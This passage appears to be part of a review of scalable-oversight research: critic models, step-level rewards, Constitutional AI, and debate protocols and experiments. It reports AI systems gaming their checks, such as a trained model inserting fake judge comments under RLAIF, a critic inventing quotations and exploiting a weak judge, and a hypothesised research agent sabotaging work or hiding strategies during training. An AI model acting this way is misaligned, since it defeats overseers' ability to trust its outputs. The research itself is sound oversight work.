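This was good evidence that critics improve the labels, but McAleese and colleagues did not test whether better labels lead to a better model. They considered that test too expensive because it would have meant running the whole training process twice. OpenAI announced in *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) that it was starting to build similar critics into its labelling process. The technique was therefore on its way into product training, though a plan is weaker evidence of adoption than a report of regular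 use.

### Rewarding each step

Supervisors can also split up the judging by checking an answer one step at a time. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected 800,000 human labels marking individual steps of mathematical solutions as correct, incorrect or unclear. They trained a reward model to predict these labels, then scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were correct. One doubtful step therefore pulls down the score of an otherwise good solution. For example, a solution whose three steps have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 scores about 0.41.

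The researchers had a model write many solutions to each problem and used the reward model to choose one. The chosen solution was correct for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, the reward model scored 72.9%, against 63.8% for one trained only on final answers. Step labels show where a solution went wrong, and they don't reward a correct answer reached by bad reasoning. But *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that a correct step doesn't always help reach the answer.

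An earlier comparison on simpler problems, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), found less difference between the two kinds of feedback. Feedback on final answers produced correct answers with little labelling, but sound reasoning needed feedback on the steps or something close to it. The paper recommended judging outcomes wherever a reliable and complete check exists, which helps explain the later spread of RLVR.

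Lightman and colleagues used the reward model only to choose between finished solutions. Training a model directly against it is riskier. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained this way can learn to exploit the step-level reward model's errors without reasoning any better.

### Constitutional AI and RLAIF

Critics and step labels still leave the final judgement to a person. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in December 2022, has a model make many of those judgements. The "constitution" is a written list of principles, for example that an answer should not help with illegal acts. The training has five steps.

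1. A model that has already learned to be helpful answers prompts designed to provoke harmful replies.
2. The developers give the model one of the principles and ask it to criticise its answer and rewrite it. They can repeat this with other principles.
3. A model learns to imitate the rewritten answers.
4. This model writes two answers to each new prompt, and an AI judge chooses the one that better fits a principle.
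5. The choices train a reward model, and reinforcement learning proceeds as in RLHF.

The last two steps are reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In the original experiments, the AI judge compared answers only for harmlessness, while people compared them for helpfulness. Anthropic has used the method to train its Claude models, so it belongs at the highest adoption level.

Constitutional AI descends from the 2018 proposals, but less directly than CriticGPT does. Dario Amodei co-wrote both the amplification paper and the Constitutional AI paper, and both papers are about making a small amount of human supervision go further. The method is closer to RLHF with a different source of comparisons. It doesn't split up hard questions or help a person judge an answer. McAleese and colleagues therefore class it as self-correction, which improves a model's output, rather than scalable oversight,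 which improves a human's judgement. Someone could still have thought of asking a model to make the comparisons without amplification.

### AI graders in training and products

The Chinese company DeepSeek made an AI critic central to training a model to write mathematical proofs in ordinary language, where checking a final answer isn't enough. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) used scores from human experts to train a verifier to list a proof's flaws and score it 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score for invented reasons, so the researchers trained another model to check whether the reported flaws were real.

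The verifier's score then became the reward for the model that wrote the proofs. As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, so the researchers ran the verifier many times on each proof and kept the flaws that repeated checks confirmed. They used the results as labels to train a better verifier. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human labelling entirely, and in spot checks its labels agreed well with experts' judgements. The finished model also checked its own proofs in a similar way while solving problems, and repaired the flaws it found. With a large amount of computing, it scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university mathematics competition in which the top human score was 90.

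AI code reviewers have also become products. OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot can comment on a proposed change to a program before a developer accepts it. This is similar to CriticGPT's task, but the criticism goes to the customer and need not influence the training of later models.

### The missing recursion

Both 2018 proposals relied on repeated rounds in which each new model was supposed to help people supervise the next, so that oversight would improve as fast as the systems it had to check. The techniques now in use mostly involve only one such round. McAleese and colleagues described critique as "only the first step" of recursive reward modelling, and did not know when a further step would be appropriate or whether critique would work for it.

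DeepSeek's method comes closest to the 2018 proposals, because its verifier and proof writer improve in turn. But it was built for mathematics, where experts can agree on whether a proof is valid. It also removed people from the labelling, while those proposals relied on a person's judgement in every round to keep the model's goals tied to human values. Nobody has shown that a similar loop would stay reliable for decisions like the transit one, which depend partly on what people care about.

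In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics problems with a smaller, unchanging model as its judge. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems, and the model in training soon overtook it. The model's accuracy peaked at about 73% and then fell, while the judge's rewards kept rising, because the model had learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted. An even weaker judge failed sooner. Adding an opponent that argued against each answer kept the judge reliable for much longer.

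## Does debate help a judge find the right answer?

The central idea of debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, is to have an opponent argue against each answer. In later experiments with human and AI judges, debate usually helped when skilled debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not read. It helped much less reliably when everyone had the same information.

### The rules of the game

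Two copies of a model receive a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information. Only one debater can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Both may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one.

Irving and colleagues imagine two debaters, Alice and Bob, advising someone on where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped the debate before Bob's answer would have chosen Alaska for a bad reason, so the debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind.

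The debaters follow a single line of argument instead of listing everything in favour of each place, and a debater who switches to a new suggestion halfway through loses. This keeps debates short. In the same way, an amateur can learn which of two Go professionals is stronger by watching one game, without studying all the games they could have played.

The purpose of debate is to train models. A model that has learned to win debates should open with an answer that survives criticism, so users could read that answer and skip the debate.

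In the first experiment, which used no language, a small neural network acted as the judge and had to recognise handwritten digits from a few visible pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels. When two players who could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels, one to support the true digit and the other a false one, the judge's accuracy rose to 88.9%. The lying player had to name its false digit at the start. When it could switch digits during the game, accuracy fell to 74.4%. The honest player had a clear advantage, but neither player could fake a pixel.

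### What a limited judge can decide

Irving and colleagues also made a theoretical argument from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. They replaced the human judge with an efficient program *H*, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. *H* reads the question *q* and the debaters' statements, then outputs true or false.

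Without help, *H* can decide only the problems in the class P, which a program can solve quickly by itself. If one agent proposes a solution *x*, *H* only has to check it. This gives the class NP, which contains problems of the form

∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*)

The symbol ∃ means "there is", so the formula asks whether some *x* makes *H* output true. Large sudoku puzzles belong here, because a completed grid is easy to check even when it was hard to find. An opponent who may reply with any statement *y* changes the formula to

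∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*)

The symbol ∀ means "for every", so Alice now needs a statement that holds up against every possible reply. Each further turn adds another ∃ or ∀. If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, again up to a fixed power, then by the theorem every problem in the class PSPACE has a quick judge for whom optimal debate gives the right answer. PSPACE contains all the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, including perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns.

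Counting prime numbers shows how debate can help a judge find the right answer. There are six primes from 1 to 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose Alice claims there are seven. The judge can add small numbers and test whether a single number is prime, but has no time to test all sixteen.

1. Alice has to split her claim in two. She says there are four primes from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16, and the judge confirms that 4 + 3 = 7.
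2. Bob disputes the second half, which really contains two. Alice says there is one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16.
3. Bob disputes the range from 13 to 16. Alice claims one prime in 13–14 and one in 15–16.
4. Bob disputes 15–16, and Alice has to say that 15 is the prime.
5. The judge tests 15, finds that it equals 3 × 5, and rules against Alice.

If a total is false, at least one of its two parts must be false, so Alice cannot avoid this by splitting the numbers differently. If she had said six, Bob would have had nothing to dispute. Each split halves the range, so a debate about a million numbers needs only about 20 splits and still ends with one test.

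Irving and colleagues described these results as analogies. The theorem assumes debaters that play perfectly and a judge that never makes a mistake on the last step. Experiments would have to show whether people come close enough to such a judge.

### Obfuscated arguments

Bob's part in the counting game is harder than it looks, because he has to know how many primes each half contains to choose the right half to dispute. The theorem assumes he has unlimited computing power, so he can count them. But a real debater may be sure that a conclusion is wrong without knowing where the argument for it fails.

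In trials with human debaters in 2019 and 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran into what Barnes called the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020). Suppose a dishonest debater presents a chain of 100 steps, one of them false, and neither side can tell which. Each step looks 99% likely to be true. The honest debater can challenge only one step, and a random choice finds the false one in one debate out of 100. In the other 99, the judge examines a sound step and sides with the dishonest debater.

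If judges rejected any argument that an opponent called obfuscated, a dishonest debater could make the same complaint about a long, correct proof. In such cases a lie is easier to tell than to refute, but the programme depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) explains that this problem cast doubt on whether debate could break highly complex questions into simple ones. Newer rules, such as the prover-estimator protocol, avoid the problem only for questions that are stable enough, which roughly means that small errors about single steps don't change the final answer.

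### Early trials with human judges

In most early experiments, judges answered multiple-choice questions about long science-fiction stories. Because the stories were invented, judges couldn't rely on what they already knew. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to argue for a correct or an incorrect answer. Then 194 online workers chose between the two answers, with 90 seconds to look at a story of about 5,000 words.

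Some judges saw only the story, some also saw short extracts that the writers had picked out, and some saw the story, the extracts and the arguments. About half of the questions had a wrong answer that had tempted both hurried and careful readers. On these questions, accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with extracts, and 71.7% with extracts and arguments. The extracts improved accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further. In a follow-up survey, nearly a quarter of the workers said they mistrusted and ignored the arguments.

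The writers had not seen each other's arguments, so nobody had pointed out the flaws in the false ones. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues therefore added written counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). They also gave 16 carefully selected judges up to five minutes for each decision. Judges were right 72.2% of the time after reading everything and 74.8% of the time without any arguments, a difference that was not statistically significant. These judges could still search the story themselves, which may have left little for the arguments to add.

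### Hidden stories and consultants

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues hid the whole story from the judge, but debaters could quote short extracts, which the software marked as genuine. The debaters answered each other over several rounds, and the judge could ask questions and decide when to end the debate. The 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges, included 12 members of New York University's debate team.

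Michael and colleagues also wanted to separate the effect of having an opponent from the effect of talking to someone who had read the story. For comparison, they introduced consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. They intended this as a worst case of RLHF, in which raters cannot tell true answers from false ones and training rewards whatever sounds right.

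Judges were right in 84% of 154 human debates and 74% of 96 human consultancies. Debates averaged 2.7 rounds and consultancies 4.0. Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. When judges got a consultancy wrong, it was most often because they hadn't got the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent could quote that evidence. In the debates that judges got wrong, the most common problem was that the honest debater had missed something useful in the story. Judges had ended a quarter of these debates after one round, before either debater could answer the other's opening statement.

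Debate's advantage over consultancy was barely statistically significant, and the two conditions were not perfectly matched. The team began collecting debates in February 2023 but didn't develop the consultancy comparison until June, and the group of participants changed over those months.

With GPT-4 in place of the human experts, debate had no advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 often repeated quotes it had already used and rarely responded to its opponent's points. It was also bad at misleading judges, who were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one.

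### Debates between language models

A few months later, better models and more careful preparation gave a different result. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues again hid the stories from the judge and provided a tool for verifying quotes. For each turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of its argument, and a second model chose the one most likely to persuade the judge.

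Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with only the question and the two answers. AI judges scored 76%, 54% and 48%. An AI judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed much of the gap. Keeping only the debate judgements in which people were at least 75% confident retained 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%. Letting human judges ask questions during the debate did not make them more accurate.

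Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were. As debaters became better at winning, they improved more when defending the correct answer than the incorrect one, so judges became more accurate. Judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. This is the best evidence so far that competition favours the truth, although it comes from one kind of question with reliable quotes.

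Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether debate's advantage extended beyond questions about stories hidden from the judge. They used 128 questions from each of nine sets, which included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images. Gemini 1.5 Pro usually played the debaters and consultants, and four different models served as judges.

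Debate beat consultancy on every set of questions, but it did not always beat the judge answering alone. Debate helped when the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, though a judge that could read the article did better still. On the other questions, debate gave a small advantage or none, even when the judge was weaker than the debaters. The judge models may have been unprepared for the role, because developers usually train models to answer questions directly rather than to weigh opposing speeches.

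### When a critic helps a weak judge

A judge that can't see the article clearly needs help, but in many real tasks the judge can see everything and still not understand it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied this situation with 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A stronger model proposed a solution, a second copy of it acted as a critic that could agree or disagree, and a weaker model then decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

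The judges' scores are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge handles correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. Debate improved the score in three of five model pairings. The gains were 15.7 points when Opus 4.5 judged Opus 4.6 on logic puzzles, 14.0 points when Gemini 3 Flash judged Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 14.0 points for two Qwen models on programming. A simpler prompt reduced the Qwen gain to 7.3 points. The other two pairings showed no clear change.

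In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling good solutions from bad ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describe a program that was supposed to build a tree (a branching diagram) whose branch sizes add up to a given total. The judge first approved the program after trying the examples supplied with the problem. The critic then pointed out that the total for a tree with *n* points is at least 2*n* − 1. The judge checked this minimum by working it out itself, tried a tree with three points and a total of 3, saw that the smallest possible total was 5, and rejected the program.

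In another case, the critic correctly warned that a program failed when its input was 0, but the judge dismissed the warning by citing a special rule for 0 that the program did not contain. This judge belonged to one of the unsuccessful pairings. In the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, it had done its own checking 67–82% of the time without a critic, but only 16–31% of the time with one.

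Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the successful pairings, verdicts based on that message alone agreed with verdicts after a full debate 94–99% of the time. A single criticism is much closer to what CriticGPT does than to the long exchanges of the 2018 proposal. Later rounds may still be useful when models train on debates, but these experiments did not test that. Five pairings are also too few to establish a general rule about which judges benefit.

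### Correcting mistaken beliefs

Judges often have an opinion before the debate starts, a difficulty that stories and puzzles leave out. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. They selected participants so that roughly half began with a false general belief about their topic. Claude Opus 4.5 then argued both sides.

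The study had 507 human participants in five conditions. When one person judged one debate on the same statement, accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards. In consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The two groups started from different levels, so their final scores are closer together than the changes suggest. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy, so 57.6% is a real improvement but still not very reliable.

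Combining several people's judgements worked better. When the researchers pooled the judgements after the debate and gave confident judges more weight, group accuracy was 65.3%, up from 45.8% before the debate. Letting people discuss the debate with each other first did not add to the benefit.

Debate did not make most AI judges more accurate. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but three other commercial models showed no significant change. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. It is therefore risky to assume that a cheap AI judge can replace a human one because debate helps people.

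### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from whether the debaters know something that the judge does not. When the judge can't see the story, each quote provides new information, and the opponent can supply whatever the dishonest debater leaves out. The AI judges in Carro and colleagues' study had probably met many of the relevant facts in training. The commercial models started at 85–93% accuracy, so debate could lower their accuracy much more than it could raise it. Verified quotes also matter. Khan and colleagues warned that without them, a dishonest debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer was right.

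The effect of the gap in ability between debaters and judge is harder to interpret. A judge as capable as the debaters may have nothing to learn from them, while a very weak judge may not follow the argument. Kenton and colleagues found that, on questions without a hidden article, debate had small advantages when the judge was weaker than the debaters, but not too weak. The results for Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemma fit this pattern. But people also gained from debate, though they presumably knew much less than the debaters about these topics, so a single scale of ability can't explain all the results. Elasky and colleagues suggest a more precise test, in which developers measure, before using debate, whether the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and whether the judge checks the critic's objections.

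Prior beliefs can work against debate, as Irving and colleagues feared in 2018, because people tend to accept arguments more readily when they already agree with the conclusion. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave participants GPT-4's answers to difficult questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, and let them research the answers online. Participants were more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. The story experiments avoided this problem because nearly all judges began with no preference. Carro and colleagues found that debate could overcome false beliefs in people. But when they gave models a false belief in their instructions, debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1% and raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3.5% to 20.2%.

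The choice of comparison can decide whether debate appears to succeed at all:

| Experiment | Judge without help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters, human judges | 50% (guessing) | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters, human judges | 50% (guessing) | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |
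| Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | 84–85% | 77% | 79% |

In the last row, the judge scores slightly higher with debate than with consultancy, but higher still with neither. Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat because the researchers make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would score exactly 50%.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a judge in consultancy. But real assistants choose their own answers and are often right. In a preliminary experiment by Recchia and colleagues, a model answered 75% of difficult questions correctly by itself. People who could chat with it scored 69%, and people who also read a one-turn debate scored 73%. Both groups would have done at least as well by accepting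 every answer the model gave, but that would not have been oversight.

Letting the consultant choose its answer makes the comparison more realistic. Kenton and colleagues found that judges were then equally likely to believe the consultant whether its answer was right or wrong. Training a model on such verdicts could make it more confident in its wrong answers. When an opponent argued against the chosen answer, judges were slightly worse at accepting correct answers but much better at rejecting incorrect ones. Elasky and colleagues also let the proposer choose, and most of their gains also came from judges rejecting wrong answers. These findings are stronger evidence for debate than results showing that it outperforms consultants whom researchers had told to lie.

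### What the experiments leave untested

The claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie has good support for questions about stories hidden from the judge, where honest debaters can prove what the text contains. It has much less support elsewhere. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) studied conversations with a single persuader and found that arguing for the truth gave AI systems less of an advantage than it gave human persuaders. When people started out unsure, the AI systems were equally persuasive whether they argued for the truth or against it. An opposing debater might restore the truth's advantage, but only if it could answer a very persuasive liar.

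The debaters who argued for wrong answers in these experiments may not have been very good at deception. Developers train commercial models to be honest, and Khan and colleagues did not know whether debate would work with models inclined to deceive. Michael and colleagues raised a similar concern about people, that there may be dishonest strategies that defeat debate but their student debaters never discovered them. Honesty would have to beat those untried strategies too to be the best strategy in a debate.

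The experiments also provide little evidence about the argument from complexity theory, which depends on narrowing a huge question to one step and having the judge rule on that step. In most of the experiments, the judge read a whole transcript and formed an overall impression. The stories and puzzles were small enough for an honest debater to find the relevant evidence, so they were a poor test of obfuscated arguments, which need long chains of reasoning.

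Finally, the theory predicts honest answers only from debaters that have trained until neither can improve. None of the language models in these judging experiments had been trained with reinforcement learning on the judge's verdicts. Such training would reward models both for finding better arguments and for exploiting the judge's weaknesses.

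## Training models by debate

Irving and colleagues designed debate as a way to train models, but training can only favour honesty if an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computation. The 2018 theorem assumed that debaters had unlimited computation, which hid the problem of obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can find. Two later protocols are designed to work without that assumption.

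### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents a protocol that limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. The protocol's simplest form has three steps.

1. Alice answers the question and writes out her whole argument.
2. Bob either accepts the argument or names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step.

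Bob can find any flaw by checking each step, because Alice has left nothing out. An honest debater can therefore win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

Many steps depend on judgements that people disagree about, so in another version Alice states how likely a person is to agree with her. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine her reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out one study and gives a probability of 3/4 that a person would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 3/4.

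The number of human judgements needed depends on *K*, which measures how much small errors in the judgements can change the conclusion. If *K* stays fixed, a long argument needs no more human judgements than a short one. But with *K* = 1, the published formula requires millions of samples of human judgement to settle one disputed step.

The main assumption is that Alice can write out an argument that a person could check in full, given enough time. For a large computer program, she would have to document how and why every piece works. The 2018 proposal was meant to avoid this by letting debaters explore only a small part of a huge argument.

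### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to arguments that nobody writes out in full. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, and doesn't have to find the flaw.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns a small reward if her answer fits his estimate.
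2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. These probabilities imply a new probability for the original claim. If it differs from Bob's earlier one in the direction Alice predicted, she gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses.
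5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the two repeat steps 2 to 4 for it.
6. In the last round, a human judge rules on the remaining claim, and Alice's reward depends on how far Bob's estimate was from the ruling.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains, and the stakes rise with each round.

Suppose Alice makes a false argument from five subclaims. One of them is false, but neither player can tell which. In ordinary debate, Bob would have to guess and would pick a true subclaim four times out of five. In this version, he can give each subclaim a probability of 80% and still give the whole argument a probability of zero. If Alice picks a subclaim for the judge and says that 80% is too low, she gains 0.2 in four cases out of five and loses 0.8 in the fifth, so on average she gains nothing.

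Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that this works more generally. An honest Alice with a suitable argument can always expect a positive reward. For every dishonest Alice who offers only a few subclaims at a time, there is a Bob who can keep her average reward close to zero using computing power comparable to hers. But the proof constructs Bob with a procedure that requires knowing the right answers, so nobody could run it in practice. The proof shows that a good Bob exists, but not that training would find him.

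Alice's argument must also be stable. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion must change with probability at most *ρε*, where *ρ* is a fairly small number. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so *ρ* is 4. If a claim depends on ten subclaims all being true, *ρ* is 10. Training needs roughly *ρ*^*d* debates to get a useful signal, where *d* is the number of rounds. With five rounds, that is about 1,000 debates when *ρ* is 4 and 100,000 when it is 10.

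If Alice has only an unstable argument, she loses even when she is right, which makes the protocol safer but less useful. This is a problem for mathematical proofs, because one wrong step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, software that checks every step of a proof, and use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

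In the discussion below Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Beth Barnes, who described the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, admired the mathematics but did not think it should change many minds about the problem. She explained that the original challenge was to tell a dishonest argument from an honest one that is long and delicate, and rejecting both doesn't do that. Irving agreed. Nobody yet knows how many important questions have stable arguments.

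The first version of the main theorem also contained an error in the definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed it, and are co-authors of the July 2026 version.

### A safety case that relies on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outlined one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. Most of them worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. A developer would have to defend four claims:

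1. Training has continued until neither debater could do much better by changing its strategy.
2. Debaters at that point give wrong or dishonest answers only rarely.
3. Further training during use keeps the error rate from rising.
4. The setting can tolerate that many errors.

Buhl and colleagues support the last claim by imagining the agent working in an offline data centre. It might run for 12 hours and send back something like a research paper, after which the company resets the data centre. A few bad answers would then do limited damage.

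The claim that good debaters are mostly honest relies on prover-estimator debate, which was unpublished at the time. The sketch also assumes that human judgements are reliable enough and that the models try every strategy that would earn a high reward. A model might deliberately avoid a good counterargument during training so that training could not reinforce it. Buhl and colleagues did not know how to rule this out and said nobody could yet make a strong safety argument along these lines. They wrote the sketch mainly to identify the missing research.

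### Early training experiments

An early attempt to train debaters failed to make judges significantly more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), by Arnesen, Rein and Michael, reported the first success. They trained a model by having it debate itself about long stories, with the debaters knowing more than the judge. Judges answered more accurately after the training, which showed that training can make debates more informative. But each debater had to defend an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time, so the experiment did not show whether debate teaches a model to choose better answers.

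In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to use prover-estimator debate to train Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights, again on questions about long stories. Commercial models judged the final subclaims. The estimator learned to bring its probabilities closer to those verdicts, while the prover received rewards for exposing bad estimates and reaching correct answers.

Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover hardly changed its behaviour. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it could read the story.

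Guan and Hou concluded that the protocol's incentives do not reliably turn into behaviour that models can learn by gradient descent. This is a real gap in the theory, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues' proof does not provide a usable training method. Guan and Hou also argued that small models were not the main cause, but their experiment cannot settle that, because a prover that can't write relevant subclaims hardly tests the protocol. The debates were also short, and none tested obfuscated arguments.

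### Google DeepMind's experiment

The strongest evidence comes from the 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues, in which a model trained against an unassisted AI judge learned to fool it. In the debate version, Alice solves a mathematics problem and Bob criticises her solution. One model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, plays both roles and learns from both. The judge is the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stay fixed.

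The judge votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice's reward *r* is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is 1 − *r*. If six votes go to Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

They measured the judge's quality with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (*TP*·*TN* − *FP*·*FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

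*TP* and *FN* are the numbers of correct answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and *FP* and *TN* are the same for wrong answers. A perfect judge scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0.

Suppose 75 of 100 answers are correct. A judge that accepts 70 of those and 15 of the wrong ones is right 80% of the time and has an MCC of 0.40. If Alice learns to fool the judge, it might accept 74 correct answers and 24 wrong ones. Its accuracy then falls only to 75%, but its MCC falls to 0.08. The judge has almost stopped telling right answers from wrong ones, and the MCC reflects this much more clearly than the accuracy does.

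| Training method | Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---:|
| RLAIF | Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Debate | Judge, after Bob's criticism | 74.7% |
| RLVR | Known answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between RLAIF and RLVR, a gain of only about two percentage points. The figures combine three RLAIF runs, four debate runs and one RLVR run.

The stability of the judge matters more, because on tasks without known answers developers can't see when accuracy starts to drop and so don't know when to stop training. The judge's MCC fell steadily under RLAIF but held up for much longer under debate, where Alice's accuracy also stayed near its peak.

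The transcripts help explain the difference. Under RLAIF, Alice learned to insert fake comments from the judge or Bob, and was doing so in about 90% of her answers by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Alice did not learn to fake comments when Bob was there to criticise her.

In early trials, critics that did not learn during training gave results no better than RLAIF, so the critic, Bob, apparently had to improve along with Alice.

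### Critics that exploit the judge

Bob also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs with no limit on the length of his criticisms, he wrote more and more, won almost every debate, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will usually lead to such exploitation unless developers restrict the players. However, 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle mistake.

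Even with the limits, Bob was not very honest. He was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. But his reward depended only on Alice losing, and by the end he rarely conceded anything. He used bold type and capital letters, and with a weaker judge he invented quotations from Alice's solution. Kenton and colleagues regard a dishonest Bob as acceptable if Alice's first answers improve, much as a lawyer may argue for a guilty client, but they did not find these tactics reassuring.

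The weaker judge could not reason privately and had to answer in fewer than fifty words. With this judge, letting Alice reply to Bob raised her accuracy almost to the level she had reached with the normal judge and no reply. Replies gave no advantage with the normal judge.

In another test, the researchers trained Bob separately on known answers. Bob learned to distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones, but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the truth. This is a problem for the idea that lies are harder to tell than to refute, since Bob may recognise a lie and still fail to persuade the judge.

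Another team ran a similar experiment at about the same time, with a Qwen model and a weaker judge. Kenton and colleagues report that the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with baseless objections and reward hacking got worse. The other team had limited how long the model could reason because it could already solve most of the problems. Google DeepMind used harder problems, which left more room for improvement. Both experiments used mathematics with checkable answers, and neither shows how debate would work for tasks such as open-ended research or writing.

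### Other methods called debate

Researchers also use "debate" for methods in which several existing models discuss a question to reach a better final answer, for instance in mathematics or translation. These methods usually involve no training and no weaker judge whose reward must be protected. On reasoning tasks, such discussions do no better than a majority vote among the same number of answers, according to work that Kenton and colleagues cite.

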